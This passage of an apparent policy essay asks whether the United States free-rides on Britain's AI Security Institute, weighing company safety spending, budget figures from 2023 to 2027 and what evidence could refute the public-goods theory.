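Other measures of developers' effort can't be converted into money. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a LessWrong post, used a language model to sort publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title into safety and other subjects. This method counts a short essay the same as an experiment that cost millions. The companies' publication lists also differ, since DeepMind has an index of papers while OpenAI and Anthropic choose posts for their websites. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a range of outside testers, but the ranking doesn't measure what that work cost.

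So private spending may well be large enough to reverse the comparison. Whether it should count as an American contribution matters more than the exact sum, and there is a reasonable case that it should. Users abroad benefit from a safer model whoever paid for the work, and a government that sees companies testing their products has less need to test them again. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, the companies provide some of the good for free, and Congress spends its money on something else.

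The case against counting a company's safety work as its host country's contribution is stronger. A company that makes its own product less dangerous is reducing a risk it created, much as a factory does when it filters its smoke, and nobody would call the filter the host country's contribution to its neighbours. The company also gains customers and avoids lawsuits, and its customers in Japan and Germany help to pay for the work. Independent testing is a different service, because a buyer or a government has reason to doubt a developer's judgement of its own model.

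Some spending is also hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind's safety team could count as either British or American. If American companies' money counts as American, so do the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to Britain's biosecurity laboratory, even though the British government set up that programme.

If company spending explains the low American budget, public budgets should be smallest where developers do the most safety work, and should shrink as that work grows. The United States fits the first prediction. France would be an interesting comparison because Mistral is at the bottom of the safety ranking, but there is no usable budget figure for INESIA. The evidence so far contradicts the second prediction, since the Trump administration asked for more public money in 2026, although it also wanted companies to police themselves.

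### Whether the United States relies on Britain

A small budget does not by itself show that a state is free-riding. Lanoszka's *Do Allies Really Free Ride* treats free-riding as a failure of collective action that leaves a public good under-provided. The United States is free-riding on Britain only if it values the testing and spends less on it because Britain pays. A Congress uninterested in testing would spend the same $10 million even if AISI closed.

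The model predicts that, with such small weights, each government will cut its own budget by almost exactly one dollar for every extra dollar the other spends. The table compares the budgets, using the CSIS estimate for Britain in 2024–25.

| British year and American fiscal year | AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024 | Part of the initial £100 million | $10 million |
| 2024–25 and 2025 | About £50 million | $10 million |
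| 2025–26 and 2026 | £69 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2026–27 and 2027 | £60 million, before any October money | About $10 million so far; $27 million requested |

Between the second and third rows, Britain's budget rose by about £19 million, or $25 million. Under the prediction, the American budget should have fallen to zero, but it did not change. Britain then cut its budget by £9 million, or about $12 million, and the administration requested an extra $17 million for the American centre. This is the only change in the predicted direction, and it is probably a coincidence, because NIST justified the request by citing foreign competitors and threats to national security, and Congress has not granted the money.

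There seems to be no record of an American official citing AISI's work as a reason to spend less. The administration also appears unwilling to depend on that work. It was building its own system for testing models before release even though AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, whereas a government intent on free-riding would have relied on the British results.

Britain does not seem to have responded to the United States either, since the American appropriation never changed. The American centre did lose two directors and stop publishing evaluations in 2026, and Britain announced its large increase that October. This fits the model, but Hürriyet Daily News linked the increase to security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a simpler explanation.

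The evidence for and against the prediction is thin. There are only four pairs of budgets, the American series is flat, and the earliest British figures are uncertain. The flat American budget could mean that Congress cares only about private benefits, which don't depend on Britain, or that it renewed the previous year's figure without much thought. The budgets do rule out the one-for-one response that the simplest model requires.

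The United States may still benefit from British testing without having planned to, since American users also get the repaired models. Olson and Zeckhauser would not have called this a moral failing. They thought lecturing low contributors was pointless, because those countries were following their own interests, and recommended changing how members share the cost of each additional unit.

### What could refute the theory

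A defender who can use all five replies freely can explain any budget, so the theory does not predict what states will spend. If the United States paid $600 million, the defender could say that small states were exploiting it. If it paid $10 million, the defender could say that Britain cared more. The defender could attribute equal shares of GDP to private benefits, a single payer to a best-shot good, and any remaining gap to company money.

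Measuring size by GDP prevents part of this. Each explanation also needs evidence from outside the budgets, such as Lithuania's border with Russia in the case of its defence spending. By that standard, private benefits are the most promising explanation for AISI, since there is at least evidence of what Britain receives. Stronger British tastes are believable, but the evidence for them is mostly the budget they are supposed to explain.

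The next budgets will be a better test than the past ones because they should finally change. Britain plans to spend more on AISI, so if the United States is relying on Britain, Congress should have less reason to grant the $27 million. If private benefits drive American spending, the British increase should not affect it. If governments are reacting to the incidents of 2026, both budgets should rise, as should those of countries with no frontier developers.

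Any version of the theory would be hardest to reconcile with a general rise in other governments' spending on the most public work, such as open testing tools and shared reports, which they could have left to Britain. Private benefits could not easily explain that rise. It would suggest that governments treat each other's contributions as an example to follow, as Japan has done with AISI, whereas the theory depends on governments spending less when others contribute.
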